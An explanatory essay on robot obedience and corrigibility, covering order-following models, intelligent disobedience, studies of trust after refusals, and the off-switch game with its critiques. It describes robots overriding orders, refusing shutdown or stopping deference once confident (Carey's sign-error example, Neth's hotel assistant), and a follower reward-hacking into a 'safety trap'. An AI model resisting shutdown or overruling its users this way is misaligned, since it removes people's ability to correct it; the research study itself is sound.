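A robot with a prior about what a person wants may refuse a reasonable first order. Whether it obeys depends on somebody's guess about how often the person's orders are right. Say the drinks robot starts out 90% sure that the woman wants coffee, and she orders tea. If it assumes she is right 80% of the time, it still gives coffee a probability of 69% and brings coffee. If it assumes she is right 95% of the time, tea becomes more likely, at 68%, and it brings tea.

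The maximum-likelihood robot avoids this problem. The probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by the noise level, w/τ, so a robot that assumes twice the true noise level estimates weights twice as large but ranks the actions the same way. Milli and colleagues suggest this may be why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fixes τ at 1, works well in practice.

The result covers only one person with one noise level. It doesn't show how a self-driving car should combine orders from a careful owner and from a child who plays with the controls, because what the car does then depends on how much it trusts each of them. The result also doesn't cover a person whose mistakes follow a pattern instead of the formula.

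### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a noise level of 2. They drew the true weights, and the features of every action in every round, at random from a bell-shaped distribution. They gave the maximum-likelihood robot either too few features or too many.

When the robot's model included superfluous features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but its autonomy advantage over blind obedience still approached the maximum. When the model was missing features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and this advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always followed orders.

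This is probably because each extra feature gives the robot another way to make sense of an order. With a single feature, only two of the ten actions could ever be best, the one with the most of it and the one with the least, so an order for any of the other eight would look like a mistake. With nine or more random features, every action is best under some set of weights.

The drinks example shows how a missing feature can do harm. Suppose the woman has an upset stomach on 30% of mornings and wants tea on those days. She still orders what she wants 80% of the time, but the robot has no feature for the state of her stomach. It hears "coffee" on 62% of mornings, infers that she prefers coffee, and eventually brings it every day. The robot is then right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for an obedient robot, so its autonomy advantage is −10 points. It also never brings her tea when she feels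 ill, which an obedient robot would do on 80% of those mornings.

More orders don't correct the error. A robot that tried to estimate the person's reliability would conclude that she gives the right order only 62% of the time, and that it would gain even more by overruling her.

In this example, obeying is better when the exceptions that the robot can't see are more common than the woman's mistakes. If the wrong drink is five times as bad on a morning when she is ill, and she makes mistakes just as often, obeying is better once exceptions occur on about 5% of mornings.

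A superfluous feature does much less harm. If the robot thought that her taste might depend on the day of the week, it would learn a separate preference for each day. It would obey every order for the first two weeks, because it needs at least three orders for the same weekday before it has enough evidence to disobey one. Since she always wants coffee, it would still end up bringing her coffee every day.

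### Testing for a missing feature

The robot can use the rule about first orders to check its own model. If its features are adequate, nearly every order should be best under some set of weights, so a maximum-likelihood robot should be willing to follow nearly any first order.

In the version that Milli and colleagues simulated, the robot obeys for the first ten rounds regardless of its own estimate. For each order, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it ever received. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is close to 100%, it starts acting on its estimate in round eleven. If the share is clearly lower, it treats its features as probably inadequate and keeps obeying indefinitely.

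When features were missing, this robot earned more than one that trusted its estimate from the start, and when none were missing it did just as well. The test depends on the maximum-likelihood estimate, because a robot with a prior may refuse a first order for other reasons, so its refusals would be a less clear sign of a missing feature.

However, this test is rather crude. In these simulations, a robot with nine of the ten features would pass it, because nine are enough to make any of ten actions best under some weights. Missing one feature probably does little harm when all the features matter about equally, but it can matter a great deal if the missing feature is lava. The drinks robot would also pass, because some people prefer tea and others prefer coffee, so neither order looks strange on its own.

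Milli and colleagues also suggest a milder remedy, in which the robot obeys blindly with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time. This makes the robot more obedient early on without reducing what it can eventually achieve, but it gives no protection later if the model is wrong.

### How much autonomy?

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This is because a robot that is too obedient loses at most the benefit of correcting the person's mistakes, while one with an inadequate model can be confidently wrong for as long as it runs.

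Those who want robots to have more autonomy usually start from different cases. The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* describes a forgetful owner who tells a care robot to wash the "dirty clothes" that have just come out of the washer. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses guide dogs as the model because trainers teach them to ignore a command to step forward when a car is coming. Mirsky argues that strict obedience limits what a machine can contribute to a team.

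In both cases the robot or dog knows a fact that the person doesn't. It hardly needs to infer anything subtle about her wishes, because almost nobody wants to walk into traffic. But in Milli and colleagues' model, the person and the robot see the same situation, and the robot disobeys because her past orders suggest that she has made a mistake. The argument for disobedience is much stronger in the guide dog's case, and it doesn't automatically extend to the robot in this model.

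One of Mirsky's examples shows how easily the two can be confused. A grammar checker corrects what it classifies as a critical error in a legal document, even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Mirsky lists this as intelligent disobedience, but a lawyer who dismisses a correction may well have a reason that the software can't represent, as in the upset stomach example. Mirsky proposes starting with settings where the machine and its teammates fully share their objectives, but a missing feature can break that condition without anyone noticing.

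*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide-dog case mathematically. A leader proposes actions and can recognise those that reach the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful actions from neutral ones. The follower either obeys or blocks each proposal, and its best strategy is to obey unless the action is harmful.

Hornig and Mirsky's follower earns a point every time it blocks a harmful action and nothing for reaching the goal. It therefore has an incentive to enter what they call a *safety trap*, a set of states from which no safe action leads to the goal, so that it can go on blocking harmful proposals forever. They show that a leader can prevent this reward hacking by continuing to propose actions that lead towards the goal, as long as a safe route exists, but their proof assumes a world that doesn't change and a follower that makes no mistakes.

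The robot's ignorance is one reason for strict obedience. Another is that an obedient robot is predictable, and it is clear who is responsible for what it does. Mirsky concedes that responsibility becomes harder to assign once machines can override people, and that someone could exploit a capacity for disobedience to turn a system against its own safeguards. A person can also correct an obedient robot by giving another order, whereas a robot with a long record of her choices may give the new order almost no weight. This matters most when the order is to shut down. The drawback of strict obedience is that the robot will also obey the child in the car.

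Much of the disagreement disappears if the robot can ask. Suppose the drinks robot has learned that the woman usually wants coffee. When she orders tea, it asks whether she means it and accepts her answer, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the order. In the long run she gets the right drink this often:

| Robot | She always wants coffee | She wants tea on 30% of mornings |
|---|---|---|
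| Obeys every order | 80% | 80% |
| Acts on its own estimate | 100% | 70% |
| Asks about unusual orders | 96% | 86.4% |

Asking loses 4 points when the robot's model is right and gains 16.4 when it is wrong. The robot asks on 20% of mornings in the first case and 38% in the second, which many people would find tiresome for something as minor as a drink. Asking that often would be easier to justify if a mistake were serious.

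In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot may at first refuse an order, but must give its reasons and, in many cases, accept being overruled. A user may overrule a refusal that protects only her, or one based on ethics or law if she understands what she is asking for and accepts liability. She may not overrule a refusal that protects other people. If the robot refuses because the order could damage it, or because it has something more efficient to do, she may overrule it only in an emergency.

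This division is sensible because the person is most likely to know something the robot doesn't when the stakes are her own. But it is hard to apply consistently. Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss a robot guide dog that refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light. They hold that the owner should have no choice in that case, even though the owner is the one in danger.

The advice of Milli and colleagues still looks right for robots that have to guess what people want, except when a robot can see a serious and generally recognised danger that the person has missed. Blocking an order in that case requires little knowledge of the person's preferences, so a feature missing from the robot's model of them is less likely to make the refusal wrong.

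### When people accept a refusal

The model of Milli and colleagues evaluates only the action a robot takes and adds no penalty for disobedience. But real people might lose trust in a robot that refuses orders, or stop using it.

People don't seem to lose trust in a robot for refusing an order when the refusal is clearly justified. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) asked 55 people at two US Navy centres to read about two warehouse robots. Each was ordered to put down a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One complied, and the other refused and explained why. On a seven-point scale of willingness to rely on the robot, the one that refused scored 4.38 and the obedient one 2.86, though participants rated the robot that refused slightly less predictable.

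*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a larger test, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark. In its simulation, a robot receives orders of uncertain risk and can respond in seven ways. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. The simulated people differ in traits such as impatience and tolerance of risk.

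Kuzmenko and Shvai showed 54 participants, most of them young and living in Ukraine, ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order. Participants rated their trust in the robots on a seven-point scale. Robots that complied averaged 2.84, compared with 6.11 for those that refused with concern and 6.20 for those that refused with a safer suggestion.

In the simulation, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky orders, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8%. Four robots trained by reinforcement learning caused harm on 1.3% to 1.9% with the kinds of people they had trained on. With unfamiliar people and deliberately distorted conditions, their rate rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%, and they refused more often, roughly 26 to 31 times per episode instead of 14 to 17.

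The robot also did worse when the researchers trained it without the option to clarify an order or propose an alternative. Under familiar conditions, the share of risky orders that led to harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. A combined measure of whether the robot refused when it should, and only then, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

The benchmark's results on trust deserve less weight. Its formula raises simulated trust after a safe outcome or an explanation and lowers it after an accident, but doesn't lower it when the robot refuses a harmless order. The finding that explanations help to sustain trust therefore follows partly from the formula itself. The human ratings couldn't have shown how refusing harmless orders affects trust, because every scenario was clearly dangerous. Briggs and Wasylyshyn didn't test mistaken refusals either, and they warn that people could trust a robot that makes such errors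 less than one that always complies.

People may also be less forgiving when they are the ones who need help. In another paper called *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but it recovered better over time when the robot had given a reason. Results from *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, suggest that a robot refusing an order that is both wrong and beyond its abilities should consistently mention that the order is wrong.

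Refusal looks less favourable in studies of language models. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people requests to make of a chatbot, each with a harmless or malicious motive. Participants preferred full compliance whatever the motive. Their second choice was a vague, general answer that never openly refused, which produced less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. Such answers may keep users happy, but they also hide that the system has declined, which makes it harder for a person with a good reason to insist.

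In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants 18 questions each, with a system's prepared answers, some of them false. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. With two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

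Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Tuning a system to satisfy its users would therefore push it towards compliance, even when refusing would serve them better.

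## Why an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

Almost any task gives a robot a reason to refuse an order to shut down, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation, because a robot that is off can't finish the task. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how this reason changes when the robot is unsure what the person wants.

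In the *off-switch game*, a robot is considering a single action. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to her, measured by her true reward, and U may be positive or negative. Being off is worth 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

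This is a small *assistance game*, a model in which a person and a robot share the same payoff, the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has no separate goal to protect, so it can have a reason to bypass her only if it expects that to serve her better.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person never makes mistakes.

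| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The *incentive to defer* is how much more the robot expects to gain by waiting for her decision than by making the best choice on its own. Here it is 6 − 2 = 4, because she prevents a harm of 10 points with probability 0.4.

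Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive to defer to a rational person is never negative. A robot that waits instead of switching itself off gains the expected benefit of the good cases, which is 6 in the example. One that waits instead of acting avoids the expected harm of the bad cases, which is 4. The incentive is the smaller of these amounts, so it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the robot were 99% sure the action was good, the incentive would be 0.1.

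The result depends on her basing her choice on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time, regardless of the action's worth, waiting would yield on average only 60% of 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that modelled the person as a random part of its surroundings would reason about her in the same way. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, draws a similar contrast between agents that take their goals as settled, for which human override is a loss, and agents that are unsure of their goals.

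The argument is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. By this theorem, someone who maximises expected reward can never expect to do worse by receiving free information before a decision. In the off-switch game, the information is whether U is positive.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. She lets a good action go ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

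0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot stops deferring when e exceeds 0.4.

At e = 0.4, the person's decision to switch the robot off leaves it exactly 50% sure that the action is good. If she were any less reliable, the robot would still favour the action after she rejected it. In general, the robot has a positive incentive to defer exactly when it would expect the action to be harmful on average if she pressed the switch, and beneficial on average if she allowed the action.

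A robot should not let everyone switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to understand a fault or respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the robot act when the action is worth U. By definition,

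incentive = E[U × π(U)] − max(μ, 0)

A standard identity for the normal distribution splits the first term:

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly permission becomes more likely as the action gets better.

If μ is positive, acting is the robot's best alternative. Subtracting its value, μ, leaves −μ times the probability that she switches the robot off. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. That leaves −|μ| times the probability that she lets it act. In both cases she overrules what the robot would have done alone, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a correction. The result is

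incentive = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

(Their proof assigns the positive and negative cases the wrong way round, as does their formula for a robot that is certain of U, but the final result is correct.)

If the bell curve for U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its height at zero is 0.176. A rational person's π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the expected slope of π equals that height, and the first term is 4 × 0.176 = 0.704. She corrects the robot whenever U is negative, which happens with probability 0.309, so the incentive is 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.40. Comparing the two options directly gives the same result. Acting has an expected value of 1, and waiting has an expected value of 1.40 because it replaces every negative value of U with 0.

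If she instead misjudges the action's value by a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the expected slope falls to 0.133 and the probability of a correction rises to 0.362. The incentive is then only 0.17, and it reaches zero when the standard deviation of her error is about 3.3.

The formula's second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, like the lightning. The first is what it gains because the person's choices track the value of the action. A robot that is certain of U has σ = 0, so only the loss remains, and it never gains by deferring to someone who might be wrong. For the noisily rational person, the slope is π(1 − π)/τ, where τ is her noise level. The slope is small if she is very unreliable. It is also small if she nearly always makes the same choice, because the robot then learns little from her answer.

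### Two later versions of the game

A bell curve is symmetric, which is unrealistic for a machine that is usually helpful but occasionally disastrous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. It models a fallible person as a rational one whose goals are sometimes reversed, so that she picks the worse option on purpose. This is equivalent to making mistakes when there are only two options, because every mistake is then a choice of the worse one.

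In their version, the robot should wait instead of acting if the harm she would prevent is greater than the benefit she would block:

P(bad) × P(she stops a bad action) × average loss > P(good) × P(she stops a good action) × average gain

(This follows from the definitions. The theorem and corollary in the paper contain slips in the signs and probabilities.)

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action will gain 10 points, but there is a 5% chance that it will lose 100. The person overseeing the robot stops only half of bad actions and mistakenly stops 20% of good ones. Letting her decide prevents an expected loss of 2.5 points and gives up an expected gain of 1.9. The robot should therefore wait for her decision, which raises its expected score from 4.5 points to 5.1. When the possible losses are large enough, even a rather unreliable overseer is worth consulting.

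In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model doesn't learn the person's preferences. In a *signalling game*, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts. Here the person's message is a set of comparisons between options. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses her answers to estimate how much she would like a new recipe. It then makes the new recipe, keeps the old one or asks her to decide.

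The main results of the original game still hold. If the person can make mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her preferences. She has no incentive to send a dishonest message, because the robot is trying to maximise her reward. Benavoli and colleagues note, however, that this can fail in a single game if random error distorts her choices.

They also simulated 1,000 games in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. Three methods of estimating her preferences kept track of uncertainty and led to similar decisions. A fourth kept only the single best estimate, so the robot expected to learn nothing from her answer and therefore never deferred.

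This is a reason to be careful with the maximum-likelihood estimate that Milli and colleagues recommend for ordinary orders. An order can change that estimate before the robot acts. In the off-switch game, the robot must decide whether to let the person choose before it learns what she would choose, and a robot that relies on a single estimate has no reason to let her.

All these results hold only if asking the person carries little or no penalty. In the original example, the robot still defers if the person loses less than 4 points by being asked. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, any penalty above 0.1 points would make it act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues show that when asking carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes.

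### The cost of too much uncertainty

Uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer, so a designer might want to make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. But the robot also needs that evidence to decide what to propose.

Suppose a robot can propose one of two actions to a rational person, who will switch it off if the action is bad. Each action is worth either +10 or −10, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The evidence gives action A an 80% chance of being good and action B a 30% chance. A robot that uses this evidence proposes A. It expects 8 points if it waits for the person's decision and 6 if it acts without asking, so its incentive to defer is 2. If the designer makes it treat each action as equally likely to be good or bad, it expects 5 points from waiting and 0 from acting, so the incentive rises to 5. But it then has no reason to prefer A, and if it picks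 at random, the person gets 5.5 points on average instead of 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations of a company that sells robots to customers with different tastes. The company knows how tastes vary, and each robot gets a noisy indication of what its own customer wants. The robots were most valuable when their uncertainty matched the correct posterior. When they treated the indication as noisier than it really was, they had a stronger incentive to defer but were less valuable. Their value fell more steeply when they had more actions to choose from, so securing oversight this way probably sacrifices more value as robots take on more complex decisions.

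### Fully updated deference

A robot that starts with the right amount of uncertainty won't keep it forever. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. If a robot defers because a person knows something about its goal that the robot doesn't, it can learn this by observing her. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

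In the off-switch game, suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 and the person errs 5% of the time. As the robot grows more confident that the action is good, its incentive to defer shrinks and then becomes negative.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

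With equal stakes like these, the robot defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If she never erred, the robot's incentive to defer would approach zero as it learned more, but would never become negative. A robot that had learned everything would be indifferent between acting and waiting, and that indifference would also be a weak safeguard.

The objection also applies before the robot has learned enough, because a robot that expects to work out the right goal later may already prefer to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a similar limitation, which is that the person's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. Suppose the robot could investigate for itself and reach the wrong answer with probability d. In the original example, investigating would be worth 6 − 10d and waiting 6 − 10e, so the robot would prefer to investigate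 whenever d is smaller than e.

An obvious reply is that a robot with accurate beliefs *should* stop deferring at this point. In the last row of the table, the person gains 0.4 points on average because the robot doesn't wait for her. A robot that knows her true reward may also still shut down when it should. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that a robot in an assistance game does so under four conditions:

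- it has learned what the person values;
- it can control whether it shuts down;
- she never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed;
- it knows everything she has observed.

This answers the objection only if the robot's beliefs are accurate. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, so however much it learned about colours, it would never discover that people don't want the paperclips.

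If a robot's prior gives the true reward no weight, further learning makes the robot more confident without bringing it closer to what its designers want. Designers want an off switch largely because they suspect they have made a mistake of this kind. Uncertainty can therefore make a robot easier to correct while it is still learning, but it can't guarantee that people will be able to correct it afterward.

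### Errors in the robot's own reward model

Ryan Carey had already shown, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), that even a small chance of such a mistake can remove the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off. In one example, a robot can take a modest action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

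The faulty robot is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but under both possibilities it rates the risky action above the modest one and above shutting down. Nothing she does can change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. The overall chance of losing 50 points is 5%, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so on average she would be better off without the robot.

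If the robot's designers instead hard-code it to obey a shutdown instruction, she can order the modest action and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. She receives 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

The theorems of the off-switch game don't apply here because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. The robot might have avoided this problem by considering more possibilities, including that its formula had the wrong sign. But Carey argues that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer.

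The test for missing features that Milli and colleagues propose isn't a complete remedy either. Carey describes a robot that represents two different actions as the same one. It appears to predict the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the test, but carries out the worse action every time. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it. Carey shows that rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably achieve this. If the reward is too large, the robot shuts down when it should be working. If the designers try to make the robot exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing, tiny advantages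 on either side can determine what it does.

Carey seems right that an off switch shouldn't depend on the robot's reward model. The switch is most useful when everything else has failed, and the reward model is one of the things most likely to fail. Uncertainty is still useful, because a robot that has an incentive to accept correction is easier to work with than one that merely has a switch.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

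In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) remove this assumption and find that a robot with accurate beliefs may bypass a perfectly rational person.

In the File Deletion Game, a robot has code that would delete files for a person. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows only whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

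| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, she doesn't know which code she is approving. Her best policy is then to approve it only on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, she still approves only on version 2.0, but the average rises to 1.75. Having the robot always wait is therefore worse for her.

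The robot could tell her which code it has. She could then approve legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot can communicate everything it has observed, there is always a best arrangement in which it defers to her every time. But a robot with many sensors may observe far more than a person can take in. They also show that the robot can defer less often with a little communication than with none.

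Giving the person more information can also make the robot defer to her less. In a version with three operating systems, the robot always waits if she knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the whole number, the best arrangement is for the robot to run one kind of code without asking. Her expected reward rises from 1 to 1.33, even though she makes fewer of the decisions. This happens because the robot asks about only the other kind of code, so she can infer from being asked which kind she is judging, and her extra knowledge makes that judgement more useful.

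These examples show that helping the person and leaving her in control are separate aims, even when the robot serves her faithfully. A designer who values control as a precaution against errors like the one Carey describes might reasonably accept 1 point instead of 1.75.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) analyses two robots that can each ask for human supervision but are unsure whether their interests conflict. In some of these games, one robot becomes *more* willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less rational.

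### Robots that don't trust or want the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions whether the person's signals are reliable and whether the robot would choose to learn from them. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 points to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 points on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly.

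Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she deceives herself about what she wants. Waiting for her answer is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. If ε were 2%, Rob would favour booking even if she said no.

This is consistent with Good's theorem. Hearing Alice's answer can't make Rob worse off if Rob remains free to ignore it, but deferring to her means giving up that freedom. Rob can therefore value information about her preferences and still refuse to let her decide.

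Neth considers the reply that Rob is right not to defer. Given Rob's beliefs, asking would lower Alice's score by about 0.3 points on average when ε is 2%. Neth accepts this reasoning if Rob's prior is sensible, but designers wanted the robot to be uncertain about the reward because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right prior may be just as hard to write down. Failing to ask is riskier when an action is irreversible. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine stops climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people won't mind, it may not ask them.

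The formula from Wängberg and colleagues is partly reassuring, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify waiting for a person's decision even if that person is a poor judge. But the robot's prior has to include that loss. If the prior leaves out the possibility that people care about the colour of the sky, the risk of changing that colour gives the robot no reason to wait, however large the loss would be.

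Neth also argues that some robots may not value learning. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected reward and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid information, because it might mislead them. So do some agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic robot should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly. According to Neth, any such possibility would make it reject free information in some situations.

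The first of these cases matters for the risk-averse planning used with inverse reward design. In the original example, suppose the robot plans for the worst true reward it considers possible, and the person errs with probability e. If the action is bad, waiting is worth −10e and switching itself off is worth 0, so the robot switches itself off if there is any chance of an error. This keeps the person safe, but the robot is not much use to her because it switches off without asking for permission to act.

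One of Neth's referees suggested not building agents that are averse to risk or ambiguity. Neth replies that many people are averse to both and may want their machines to be too. Neth doesn't estimate how often a realistic robot would refuse to defer, but argues that misleading signals are common enough that nobody should assume refusals would be rare.

### Making deference a goal in itself

Aran Nayebi takes a different approach, in which the robot defers whether or not it is uncertain about the person's preferences. In Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the robot has five separate objectives, ranked in this order:

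1. wait for the person's approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task well.

The word *corrigible* describes a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off.

The robot adds up its scores on the five objectives, weighted so that a gain on a lower objective can't make up for a failure on a higher one. On deference, it scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. If task rewards range from −10 to 10 and we ignore the three middle objectives, the robot always waits when deference has more than ten times the weight of the task.

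Nayebi's guarantee for a single decision is therefore nearly true by construction, but it avoids several of the earlier objections. The robot waits even if it has learned everything about the person's preferences, has private information or considers her irrational. It also waits when it shouldn't. In the original example, if the person errs 45% of the time, this robot still waits, even though waiting yields 1.5 points and acting yields 2. It would also wait for the toddler's permission. Nayebi proves separately that corrigibility doesn't ensure good results. The proof that the person benefits on average requires, among other assumptions, that she switches the robot off whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than good.

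Nayebi extends the guarantee to robots that make many decisions, learn their objectives imperfectly and create other agents. The result is narrow because it requires the safety margin for each objective to exceed 2Rγ/(1 − γ), where R is the largest total score possible in one step and γ is the *discount factor*, the weight the robot gives to each step relative to the one before. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't be larger than the weight on that objective. R is more than four times that weight, because it includes the weights of all four safety objectives and this one is the smallest. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. The robot would then value the next step less than one-ninth as much as the present one, which rules out almost any useful planning.

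The proposal also leaves designers to work out how to measure the objectives. Nayebi suggests learning them from data and regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem. Waiting for approval is easier to recognise than everything a person values, but if the robot learns a slightly wrong idea of what counts as approval, it will rank that mistaken objective above all its others.

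## Spoken instructions and other behaviour as evidence

A robot can learn what a person wants when she writes a reward function, gives an order or presses an off switch, in each case by working out which true rewards would have made the act likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalised this method in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. A robot can treat almost anything a person does as a noisily rational choice, provided somebody specifies which options she had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. They call the link from options to behaviour the *grounding*. The robot needs it because the true reward scores trajectories, and a sentence or a push on the arm isn't a trajectory.

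If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, the probability that she chooses c is

P(c | w, C) = exp(β w · φ(ψ(c))) / the sum of the same expression over every option in C

When an option could lead to several trajectories, the robot uses their average reward. Different kinds of behaviour then differ only in C and ψ.

| What the person does | Her options | What each option stands for |
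|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on offer | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have shown | Itself |
| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push she could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Writes a proxy reward | Every proxy she could have written | The robot's behaviour under that proxy in the training environment |
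| Presses the off switch, or doesn't | Pressing it or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | An equal mixture of all the trajectories that fit the words |

The row for proxy rewards is inverse reward design, and the sum in the formula is the constant Z(w) from that method.

A robot can learn what a person wants even from her pressing its off switch. For example, a robot might be about to cross two squares of lava to reach a target worth 4 points, with the penalty for lava equally likely to be 1 point or 5 points per square. Carrying on is worth 2 points if the penalty is mild and −6 if it is harsh, while stopping is worth 0. With β = 0.5, a person would press the switch 27% of the time in the mild case and 95% of the time in the harsh one. If she presses it, the robot's probability for the harsh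 penalty rises from 50% to 78%, and the robot can use this on other maps after someone switches it back on.

The recipe also helps with behaviour that is misleading if taken literally, such as praising or scolding a robot. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. The researchers therefore treat praise as a choice of what the robot did, and scolding as a choice of what the person had expected instead, rather than as rewards of +1 and −1.

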